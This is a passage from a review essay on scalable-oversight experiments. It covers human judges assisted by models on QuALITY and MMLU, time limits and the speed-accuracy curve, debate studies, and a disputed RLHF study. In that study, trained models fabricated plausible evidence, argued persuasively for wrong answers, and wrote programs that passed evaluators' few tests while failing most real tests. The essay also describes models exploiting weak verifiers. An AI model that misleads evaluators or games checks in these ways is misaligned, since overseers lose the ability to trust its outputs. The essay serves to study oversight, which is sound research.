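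The exclusions therefore don't overturn the main result, but they limit it to people who do badly on their own. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out high scorers makes it harder to spot cases where the assistant doesn't help. They chose whom to exclude using the same unassisted scores that served as the experiment's baseline. A short screening test on other questions would have identified the strongest participants before the experiment began.

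### How participants questioned the assistant

Conversations averaged 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets on MMLU, compared with 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets on QuALITY. MMLU participants often asked for definitions and individual facts before asking about the whole question. Some then asked the assistant whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation between options so that it couldn't simply stay consistent with its earlier answers.

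QuALITY participants rarely did this. Bowman and colleagues think the time limit explains much of the difference. If they are right, participants may have skipped cross-checking because they were rushed. But participants also had less need to cross-examine the assistant because they could check its claims against the story. They typically asked for a quotation or took an unusual phrase from its reply, such as "radium gun", and searched for it in the text.

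In one conversation, a participant had to find out what a space patrolman called Dennis had lost by spending a night in the "Jovian Chamber". The assistant's first reply included a long quotation that didn't answer the question. The participant then asked about details from the answer options, including whether Dennis had been mugged, had a girlfriend or had gone into rehab. When asked about the mugging, the assistant replied "yes" and described a space battle. The participant still chose the right answer.

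Cross-checking can fail when the assistant keeps making the same mistake. One MMLU question asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. In separate conversations, the participant asked whether it was laissez-faire and then whether it was authoritarian, and the assistant answered "false" both times. It favoured democratic leadership in one reply and "participative" leadership, which wasn't an option, in the other. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian. Without web search or knowledge of the experiment, the participant had little chance of discovering the assistant's mistake.

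### Errors at full confidence

The assistant raised participants' average confidence on QuALITY from 38% to 75%, close to their actual accuracy of 76.8%. On MMLU, it raised their confidence from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

The majority votes were a much less reliable guide to the correct answer. They reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions, but only 88% of those answers were correct. On MMLU, they reached 99% on 84 questions, and 81% of those answers were correct.

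That is about 11 of the 14 wrong votes on QuALITY and 16 of the 22 on MMLU. If a developer had accepted every answer given with maximum confidence and sent the rest to experts, the experts would have seen only three of the errors on QuALITY and six on MMLU.

The voting rule made this overconfidence worse. It multiplied the probabilities participants gave to each answer, so if three people were each 80% sure of the same answer, the group would be more than 99% sure. This makes sense if people make mistakes independently, but these participants had all consulted the same assistant.

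Bowman and colleagues concluded that simply talking to an assistant was not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. They also noted that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the assistant had probably received some training on this kind of task. Oversight will matter most on tasks that are less like the ones a model was trained on.

### The same tasks with newer models

QuALITY no longer works for this kind of sandwiching experiment. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o the full stories and 2,086 questions. It answered 91.2% correctly, better than the assisted majority vote of 86.0% and 2.3 points below the reference for unhurried readers. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0%. *PEEK* (2026) calls QuALITY "relatively easy" because even small models get more than 70% right.

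Laitenberger and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models are considerably more capable. But even with GPT-4o, a participant who copied every answer would close 95% of the gap, and an experiment with 100 questions couldn't reliably detect any further improvement from oversight.

MMLU has similar problems. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) cites 84% accuracy for GPT-4o, which is the same as the excluded participant's score and six percentage points above the assisted majority vote.

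High MMLU scores are also hard to interpret. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), about 6.7% of MMLU's answer labels are wrong, so an expert who made no mistakes would score about 93%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classified 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, meaning that models may have seen them in training. Rewording questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of seven points.

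Chang and colleagues also had people answer MMLU questions with a newer assistant. For their main experiment, they recruited 650 people online, paid them a ten-cent bonus for each right answer and made them promise not to use outside tools. The table shows the results for those who could consult GPT-4o straight away.

| Subject | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
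| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| High-school mathematics | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| Physics | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% |

GPT-4o made people much more accurate in mathematics and physics, but they still did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. In the 2022 experiment, people had improved on their assistant's answers.

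Much of the loss came from how people asked their questions. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person answered wrongly on a question that GPT-4o always got right when given the full text. GPT-4o told the person the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In another 43% it gave no clear answer, often because people left out important information or asked something slightly different. This was probably more common because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting of the question.

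With a weaker assistant, Llama-3.1-8b, people did about as well in mathematics as the assistant did alone. They made some of the same mistakes when asking questions, but the assistant made more errors for them to correct.

To make oversight difficult again, researchers can use harder tasks, such as the software design task in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used weaker models as judges on three sets of expert-level questions. Like Kenton and colleagues, they consider hiding material from the judge a poor proxy for a gap in capability, and add that a judge who has all the relevant knowledge can still fall for a sophisticated lie. Their judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate and 62.1% when the two advisers could change their minds and work towards agreement.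 But Jiang and colleagues assumed that the advisers were generally honest, so these results don't show whether the method would work with a model trying to deceive the judge.

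## How accuracy changes as the limit is loosened

Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes for each QuALITY question, so their results can't show how the same people would have done with two minutes or ten. To find out, experimenters would have to give the same judges similar questions under several limits. People remember questions they have already judged, so each judge should see a question only once, with questions assigned to limits at random. Experimenters should also vary the order of the limits, because judges get better with practice.

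To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,500 judgements under each limit, even if the judgements were independent. This is one reason they have measured the effect of a model's reasoning budget more thoroughly than the effect of a human time limit.

### The speed–accuracy curve

Psychologists have long known that hurried decisions tend to be less accurate. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes the pattern in insects, rodents and primates. The usual equation for it, which *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to Wickelgren, is:

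accuracy(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before then

Here t is the time allowed, and accuracy is measured above chance, so 0 means guessing. Psychologists generally use d′, which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart. For multiple-choice questions, chance-corrected accuracy can serve a similar purpose, and its maximum is 1, for a judge who is always right.

The intercept, δ, is the time a judge needs before doing better than guessing. The rate, β, describes how quickly accuracy rises after that. The asymptote, λ, is the level at which accuracy flattens out. A judge reaches about 63% of that level at time δ + 1/β.

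Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. The judge needs one minute to get started (δ = 1), improves at a rate of 0.25 per minute (β = 0.25) and levels off at 0.8 (λ = 0.8). These invented numbers give the following curve:

| Time allowed | Units above chance | Accuracy with two options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 0.18 | 59% |
| 5 minutes | 0.51 | 75% |
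| 10 minutes | 0.72 | 86% |
| 20 minutes | 0.79 | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 0.80 | 90% |

Five extra minutes are worth about ten percentage points to a judge who has five, and almost nothing to a judge who has twenty.

The curve also shows why testing at a single time limit can't show what kind of help an assistant gives. One assistant might find passages faster, raising β to 0.35, while another might explain things the judge would never have understood, raising λ to 0.95. With a five-minute limit, either assistant would bring the judge to 80% accuracy. With thirty minutes, the judge would score 90% with the first assistant, the same as without help, and 97% with the second.

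Psychologists often measure the curve by making people wait for a tone and then answer within about 300 milliseconds. They vary the delay before the tone and usually discard answers that come too early or too late, so that everyone spends the intended amount of time on each item. Oversight experiments rarely control time this tightly, and most let judges submit early. The equation also comes from studies of decisions that take seconds at most, and it may not describe twenty minutes of reading as well.

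### Ninety seconds with a story

In April 2022, Parrish and colleagues published an experiment on whether a single round of debate helps people answer QuALITY questions. The judges were 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short reading test. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, which the judges could read for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer.

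Fourteen professional writers had read the stories and written an argument for each option, supported by one to three quotations. They earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had argued for and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. In the three conditions, judges saw only the story, the story and the quotations for both options, or the story, quotations and arguments. Judges could click on a quotation to go to its place in the story. Three judges answered each question in each condition. Judges switched conditions between rounds but never answered the same question in more than one condition.

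The researchers selected incorrect answers that most of the hurried readers in the 45-second test by Pang and colleagues had chosen, or that people who had read the whole story had found most tempting. About half met both criteria.

| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
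| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, while adding arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Judges with quotations also finished sooner, in a median of 54 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for judges who had only the story and 57 seconds for those who had everything.

Parrish and colleagues could not explain why options that had fooled hurried readers were the least effective against their own hurried judges. Part of the reason may be that only five people had tried each question in the earlier test, so some options probably fooled three of them by luck.

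In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled. They were no less accurate than the others. Those who said they read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Judges favoured whichever side had more material. Among those who saw the arguments, each extra quotation made an option about four percentage points more likely to be chosen, and every ten extra words of argument added about one point.

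About one task in ten was a catch trial. For judges who had only the story, these were the easy search questions that Pang and colleagues had used. For the other judges, the researchers paired the wrong option with an argument or quotations from a different question, which made no sense in that context. The median judge got 88.9% of the catch trials right, which suggests that most were trying. The researchers removed the 6.2% of workers who scored below 60% after at least five catch trials. This threshold was lenient for questions with two options, since a random guesser has a 50% chance of getting at least three out of five right.

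Accuracy varied a great deal between workers, and those who did well with only the story also tended to do well with quotations (a correlation of 0.30) and with arguments (0.43). Experimenters who give one group 60 seconds and another group 120 could therefore mistake a difference between the groups for an effect of the time limit. Workers' accuracy also rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten.

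### A limit that few judges reach

Before the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried three time limits on a separate group of 55 workers, with five judges per question. In the first round, everyone had 60 seconds. Several judges complained that they couldn't finish reading the arguments, so the limit was raised to 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round. In the third round, half the questions had a limit of 90 seconds and half had 120.

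Changing the time limit made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose very slightly between 60 and 90 seconds and tended to be slightly lower at 120. The small improvement came mostly from judges who had only the story, so a lack of reading time probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help.

No round included both the 60-second and 120-second limits, so comparing them also compares less experienced judges with more experienced ones. The judges' practice should have inflated accuracy at the longest limit. But the writers also got feedback between rounds, and may have become better at defending wrong answers.

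Extra time probably made little difference in the pilot because most judges wouldn't have used it, not because they had reached their maximum accuracy. Unhurried readers do far better on QuALITY than any of these judges did, and most judges in the main experiment answered before the 90 seconds were up. If one judge in five used an extra 30 seconds and became ten percentage points more accurate, average accuracy would rise by only two points.

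The pay also encouraged judges to stop early. They earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for each right answer. A judge who spent 60 seconds on each task and got 65% right would have made $24.60 an hour, while one who spent 90 seconds and got every answer right would have made $22.

Parrish and colleagues suggest that even 120 seconds may have been so short that judges rushed just as they had with 60 seconds. Those two minutes are 7–13% of the time it takes to read a story. Testing limits of 2, 10 and 20 minutes would be more informative than three limits that all rule out a full reading. Researchers should also report how many judges ran out of time under each limit.

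### Time that judges choose for themselves

Researchers sometimes look instead at how long people took when they could stop whenever they liked. Parrish and colleagues did this too, and found no correlation between workers' average time per task and their accuracy.

The relation between time taken and accuracy among judges with no time limit is weak evidence about what a longer limit would do. As *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out, people without a limit tend to answer once they feel confident. They answer easy questions quickly and correctly, then spend a long time on hard ones and still get many wrong. Extra time then seems to reduce accuracy, although each judge might have done worse by stopping sooner. Differences between judges can instead make extra time seem to help, because conscientious judges may be both slower and more accurate.

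Studies that compare people's quicker and slower answers disagree about whether the slower ones are more accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether texts were true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they were quicker, although the researchers call this result exploratory. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people's first answers were right 65.4% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 64.6% when they took more than twenty.

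*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) helps explain the disagreement. Crowd workers checked whether web addresses matched what they were supposed to describe. Workers who took longer did better on some items and worse on others, and on some items time made no difference. A link for "Switzerland" was easier to check than one for "Southern Avenue". An average over all the items would have hidden these differences.

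### The QuALITY experiments side by side

Experiments with QuALITY have used time limits from 45 seconds upwards, but their raw scores can't be compared on a single speed–accuracy curve because some used two answer options and others four. A score of 60% is close to guessing with two options but well above it with four. Chance correction puts both on the same scale by expressing a judge's gain over guessing as a fraction of the largest possible gain. A score of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.20 with two options and (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.47 with four. A negative value means the judge did worse than random guessing.

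| Experiment | Time with the story | Options | Other help | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds | 4 | None | 48.2% | 0.31 |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | 2 | None | 62.5–70.2% | 0.25–0.40 |
| Wen and colleagues | 3 minutes | 2 | A model's answer and argument | 57.1% | 0.14 |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | 4 | None | 48.6% | 0.31 |
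| Pang and colleagues, vote of three readers | No limit | 4 | None | 93.5% | 0.91 |

In the table, people do as well in 45 seconds as in five minutes, and worse in three minutes. The rows differ in too many other ways, though, so this probably doesn't mean that extra time is useless.

One difference between the experiments is who took part. Pang and colleagues used workers who had practised skimming these stories, and their chance-corrected accuracy rose from 0.19 in the first round to 0.45 in the last under the same limit. That increase is bigger than most of the differences between experiments in the table. Bowman and colleagues' figure is an average over four people. They excluded a speed-reader who scored 0.85 under the same five-minute limit and would have raised the average from 0.31 to 0.42.

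The questions also differ, because Parrish and colleagues kept only the most tempting wrong option for each one. Chance correction assumes that a judge who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option, but a judge facing one very tempting wrong option may be wrong more than half the time. With four options, a judge can often rule out one or two absurd ones and guess between the rest. The correction treats this as partial knowledge of the answer, so it may overstate what judges know in the four-option experiments.

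The help judges receive can matter more than the time they have. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment all had three minutes, but their chance-corrected accuracy ranged from −0.17 to 0.18 depending on which model's answers and arguments they read. Parrish and colleagues' two-turn debate study doesn't belong in the table, because every judge saw quotations, could abstain and had qualified through a pilot test.

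The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from Pang and colleagues, who drew the 45-second readers and the unhurried readers from the same pool of 45 qualified workers and used the same questions for both. Individual unhurried readers agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.88, compared with 0.31 for the hurried readers. The unhurried readers' result is somewhat too high because their own votes helped decide the answer key, but that can't account for such a large gap. People clearly do much better on these questions when they can read the whole story.

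However, two points can't determine a curve with three parameters. Accuracy might climb steeply in the first few minutes, or it might stay low until a judge has read most of the story. The similar scores at 45 seconds and five minutes are consistent with the second possibility, but none of these experiments tested a limit between five minutes and no limit, where most of the improvement may occur.

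### Experiments that varied the time

Researchers have compared time limits more directly on other tasks. In Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a water contamination case and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. People in pilot tests took about 20 minutes without a limit. In the study itself, participants worked until time ran out and could not finish early. Some had no AI model, while others could consult GPT-4o for all or part of the time.

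The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of the documents' reliability. Afterwards, participants saw the documents' titles and rated how trustworthy each document was.

| Measure | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Essay score, no model | 2.75 | 5.76 |
| Essay score, model available throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Trustworthiness rated correctly, no model | 35.3% | 44.3% |
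| Trustworthiness rated correctly, model available throughout | 28.3% | 34.0% |

The model seemed to improve essays when time was short and make them worse when there was plenty. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but there was strong evidence across all the conditions that the model's effect depended on the time available (p < 0.001). People who had the model from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes and added hardly any arguments that the model hadn't already given them. If the same happens in oversight experiments, an assistant that looks useful under a five-minute limit could be useless or harmful to judges who have half an hour.

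Rating trustworthiness is closer to what a judge does, and having the model throughout never made people better at it. With 30 minutes, people who had it throughout did significantly worse than people without it. Each document had three possible ratings, and even the best group chose the right one less than half the time. Zhi and colleagues counted unread documents as wrong, so some of the improvement with 30 minutes may come from people opening more of them. They also paid $8 for the longer session and $4 for the shorter one, which could have attracted different people.

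Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, randomly varied each person's reading time limit. Over two weeks, 110 people received three news headlines a day on their phones. Some were genuine or paraphrased, and GPT-4 had inserted false information into others. Participants had either seven seconds or as long as they liked to read each headline, then unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

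Without a time limit, people rated true headlines 1.09 points higher than false ones. With a seven-second limit, the gap shrank to 0.82, almost entirely because people rated false headlines higher. An experimenter who reported only average accuracy would miss this. In oversight, the same pattern would mean that hurried judges let more bad outputs through without rejecting many more good ones.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, came closest to measuring a full curve of accuracy against viewing time. Visitors to a website judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. After the first five pictures, software randomly limited each picture's viewing time to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. More than 50,000 people made nearly 750,000 judgements across the whole experiment.

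Accuracy on real photographs had levelled off by about five seconds, but accuracy on AI-generated images was still rising slightly between ten seconds (80%) and twenty (82%). This may be because a fake often contains a specific flaw, such as a hand with too many fingers, that takes time to find. Judges checking an AI's work may likewise keep finding mistakes after they have stopped getting better at recognising good work.

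Combining several people's judgements can make up for a short time limit. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), groups of workers labelled images that they saw for between 100 milliseconds and 2.5 seconds. Combining their labels preserved accuracy even when individuals made mistakes. Researchers who report only majority votes could therefore miss that a limit made each judge less accurate.

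Other experiments have found small or uncertain effects. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), time pressure did not significantly change the average size of participants' errors (p = 0.19). But when people gave up a correct assessment because of bad AI advice, their errors were larger under time pressure. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports slightly lower accuracy when participants spent about 20 seconds on each task instead of 30.

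The effect of a time limit can also depend on the form of assistance. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people were significantly faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision than when they saw it afterwards, but only under time pressure. An experimenter who compares two kinds of help under one time limit may therefore pick the wrong one for judges with more time.

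Time pressure also had a modest effect in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, lowering accuracy on news headlines from 72.7% to 69.6%. Unlike Shevchenko and colleagues' participants, these people became worse at telling true from false without becoming more inclined to call headlines true. Because a headline takes only seconds to read, hurrying probably lowers accuracy much less than it would with a 5,000-word story.

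## A disputed result: hurried evaluators and models trained on human feedback

In most of the experiments described so far, a judge's mistakes had no effect on the model. When a model is trained on a judge's verdicts, it can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in RLHF. People who had a few minutes to check each answer accepted far more wrong answers from the model after RLHF than before.

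A re-examination of the code has raised doubts about what caused this result, but other researchers still rely on it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites it for the claim that feedback from an evaluator who can't fully check an answer can teach a model to mislead, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats it as the closest earlier finding to its own subject.

### The reward model

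Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people tend to approve confident wrong answers, the reward model will probably learn to score them highly too.

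Wen and colleagues trained models in three settings. In two of them, a small model, Llama 2 7B, was given QuALITY questions, each with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had to choose an answer and write an argument for it. One of these settings used a task-specific reward model trained on human judgements from Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

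In the third setting, a model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection with an average of about 34 tests per problem. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (0.63).

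### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and removed those who performed badly, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be using ChatGPT. The 35 remaining readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The ten remaining programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice.

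| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

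The models were correct about as often after training as before. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors once the models had been trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase.

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong answer, so the model defended the same answer both times and only its argument changed. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore fairly direct evidence that the new arguments were better at persuading evaluators that wrong answers were correct.

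With the task-specific reward model, though, readers' errors rose by 15.6 points while their approval rose by only 6.0. Since the model's accuracy barely changed, readers must also have rejected more of its right answers. Their accuracy fell to 41.5%, worse than chance. The training seems to have made the answers harder to judge in general and the wrong ones more convincing.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether evaluators had tried less hard after the model was trained. The readers used all three minutes on answers from both before and after training. The programmers averaged 540 seconds on programs from before training and 558 on those from after it, and wrote slightly more tests for the later ones. This makes lower effort an unlikely explanation. It doesn't show whether the evaluators had enough time, because a reader who needed one more minute and a reader who needed ten would both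 be recorded as using three.

Wen and colleagues set one time limit for each task, and they acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' ability. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise in false positives would remain if readers had half an hour or if the programmers were professionals.

### How the trained models got past the checks

Before training, the reading model already made up evidence, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model could start out defending one answer and end up defending the other. After training, its made-up evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a reader who looked them up.

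After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the one written after training passed only 26.8%. But the earlier program failed the first test the evaluators wrote, while the later one passed all of their tests. Training encouraged programs like the later one because a program needed to pass only two easy tests to earn the reward.

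For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers or the full set of tests. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The comparison is less clear for reading, because the reward there did not depend on the arguments, which remained unconvincing. Readers often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection.

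### A tenth of the story

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to extend the experiment to feedback from AI models. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. But their trained models each chose a single letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

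Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause in the code and found that training used only about the first 480 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of an average QuALITY text. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. It rated 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as insufficient. These figures are a model's estimates, but GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when given the full stories, so it could at least understand them well enough to answer.

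The reward models received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but none of the story. So they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, or a right answer from a wrong one that sounded just as good. The trained model usually couldn't work out the right answer either, so the most promising way to get a higher reward was to guess and argue well.

Chandna and colleagues criticise the original paper for mentioning neither of these choices. An appendix to that paper does list the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss this. The paper never mentions shortening the stories.

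The code setting had a milder version of the same problem. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit on program length encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. They didn't test this, and would be somewhat surprised if the two limits explained most of the effect on code.

### Training with the full text

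Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model. Llama 2 can't take in such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story. To separate the effect of full access to the story from the effects of these other changes, they also ran the new setup with the original restrictions on the story.

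| Setup | Story seen by trained model | Story seen by reward model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First 480 tokens or so | None | About 52% | About 50% |
| New model and prompts, full text | All | All | 49% | 72% |
| New model and prompts, restricted text | First 480 tokens or so | None | Not reported | Little better than chance |

The last two rows show that the model learned to answer questions correctly when the text was available, but learned almost nothing about which answers were right when it wasn't.

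The last row also complicates the explanation in Chandna and colleagues' summary, which attributes the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing text. That pattern disappeared even in the run with restricted text, so the new model or the new prompts must have made a difference too. They didn't test those two changes separately. Each run with long texts needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

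Chandna and colleagues also defined the problem as reward going up while accuracy goes down, but in the original human study, approval rose while accuracy barely changed. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still be getting better at persuading people, and only a new human study would show whether this was happening. They didn't run one, and they retrained models in only one of the three settings.

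### The authors' defence

In a reply to the re-examination, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. People with limited time can't check every answer against a long story, and the reward model was meant to imitate them. They pointed out that judges in earlier hidden-text debates hadn't seen the story either. Similarly, the code setting used two easy tests to simulate evaluators who had little time to write their own.

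They defended shortening the inputs by noting that popular training software often does so and that many companies lack the computing power that leading laboratories use to train on long texts. They also described the experiment as a model organism, a system in which researchers deliberately create a flaw to study its effects. But they still considered the deception unintended, because they had neither instructed the model to mislead people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

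A reward model that can't see the story is a poor imitation of a person who has the story and three minutes, because the person can search the text and find out in a few seconds that a quotation is invented. The judges in the hidden-text debates couldn't search the story either, but software confirmed which quotations were real, and an opponent could expose a misleading one. Wen and colleagues' reward models had neither safeguard.

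The evaluators' lack of time also can't justify shortening the story for the trained model, because it doesn't limit how much text an AI can process. In an oversight experiment, the model should have more information than its judges. Here the model was given fewer than 500 words of each story during training, while the people in the final test could read 500 to 1,000 words in three minutes and search the rest.

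The reply is also somewhat at odds with the original paper. Wen and colleagues presented their method there as a standard form of RLHF and contrasted it with experiments that used rewards designed to be exploited. Someone who read only the paper would expect the result to apply to ordinary training. If the experimenters weakened the reward models on purpose, the result applies to training where the reward model lacks the evidence it needs, and they would have to show separately how common such training is.

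### What remains of the result

Chandna and colleagues found no fault with the human measurements, and people did accept more wrong answers from these particular models after training. It is uncertain whether the same would happen in an RLHF setup that gave both models the text.

Their successful run doesn't settle that question, because a model can become both more accurate and more misleading. Suppose its accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as it did with the full text, while readers' false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward model. Readers would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and about 20 after. The model would be more useful overall, but readers would be much less likely to notice any given mistake.

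Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and there is other evidence that it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a theorem about evaluators who see only part of what a model did. If the highest-rated behaviour differs from the best behaviour, the model must make evaluators overestimate its work or give up some real performance to look better. The theorem describes fully optimised behaviour, so it doesn't predict how large the effect will be in a real training run.

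In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test in which assistants describe products, it also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Khan and colleagues had found something similar without any training. In their experiment, a single adviser that had read a whole story argued to a model judge that couldn't see it. The judge became less accurate when they selected the adviser's most persuasive arguments, so a model can mislead a judge even when it has all the relevant information.

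### Three different limits

The time limit in the title of this section applied only to the final test. In the reading setting with the task-specific reward model, access to the story and time varied as follows:

| Person or model | Access to the story | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People whose judgements trained the reward model | Quotations only | None |
| Reward model | None | Not applicable |
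| Trained model, during training | First 480 tokens or so | Not applicable |
| Evaluators in the final test | Whole story | Three minutes |

The general reward model learned partly from hasty judgements. Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced feedback like the Chatbot Arena votes often comes from untrained users who spend as little as a minute on it. But they didn't compare this reward model with one trained on slower votes about the same prompts. The experiment therefore shows how well hurried people catch the mistakes of a model that learned from an uninformed reward model, but not how haste among raters changes what a model learns. The code setting comes closer to showing that effect, since its reward imitated the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

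Limiting the people who provide ratings changes which mistakes the reward model learns to make. If the limit applies only to people in a final test, it changes how many errors they miss but doesn't change the model. Restricting the reward model's evidence determines which kinds of good work it can recognise, and restricting the trained model's evidence can make good work impossible. Reporting only a time limit, such as "three minutes per answer", leaves out most of what the model learned from.

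The effects of these limits don't simply carry over from one model to another. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models 814 times to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. Training with a grader that knew the answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, but a preference for long answers carried over in all eight runs that tested it. If the same is true of reading, giving the story to the reward model alone wouldn't teach the trained model what happens in stories it can't read, but a preference for confident arguments could easily spread to new questions.

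Training can also amplify a grader's errors. One of Yue and Vance's graders rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The model trained with this grader refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still named most of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

Experimenters can test the effect of a limited grader by keeping the starting model fixed and changing only the grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same starting model against several weakened automatic checkers and scored every output with an exact checker for comparison. Training on the exact score raised performance on new problems from 0.731 to 0.871. With one weakened checker, the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps, and its true score ended at 0.714. The model exploited other checkers when they gave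 too much credit for something it could do. Training with a weak grader may therefore produce a model that cheats or one that hardly learns.

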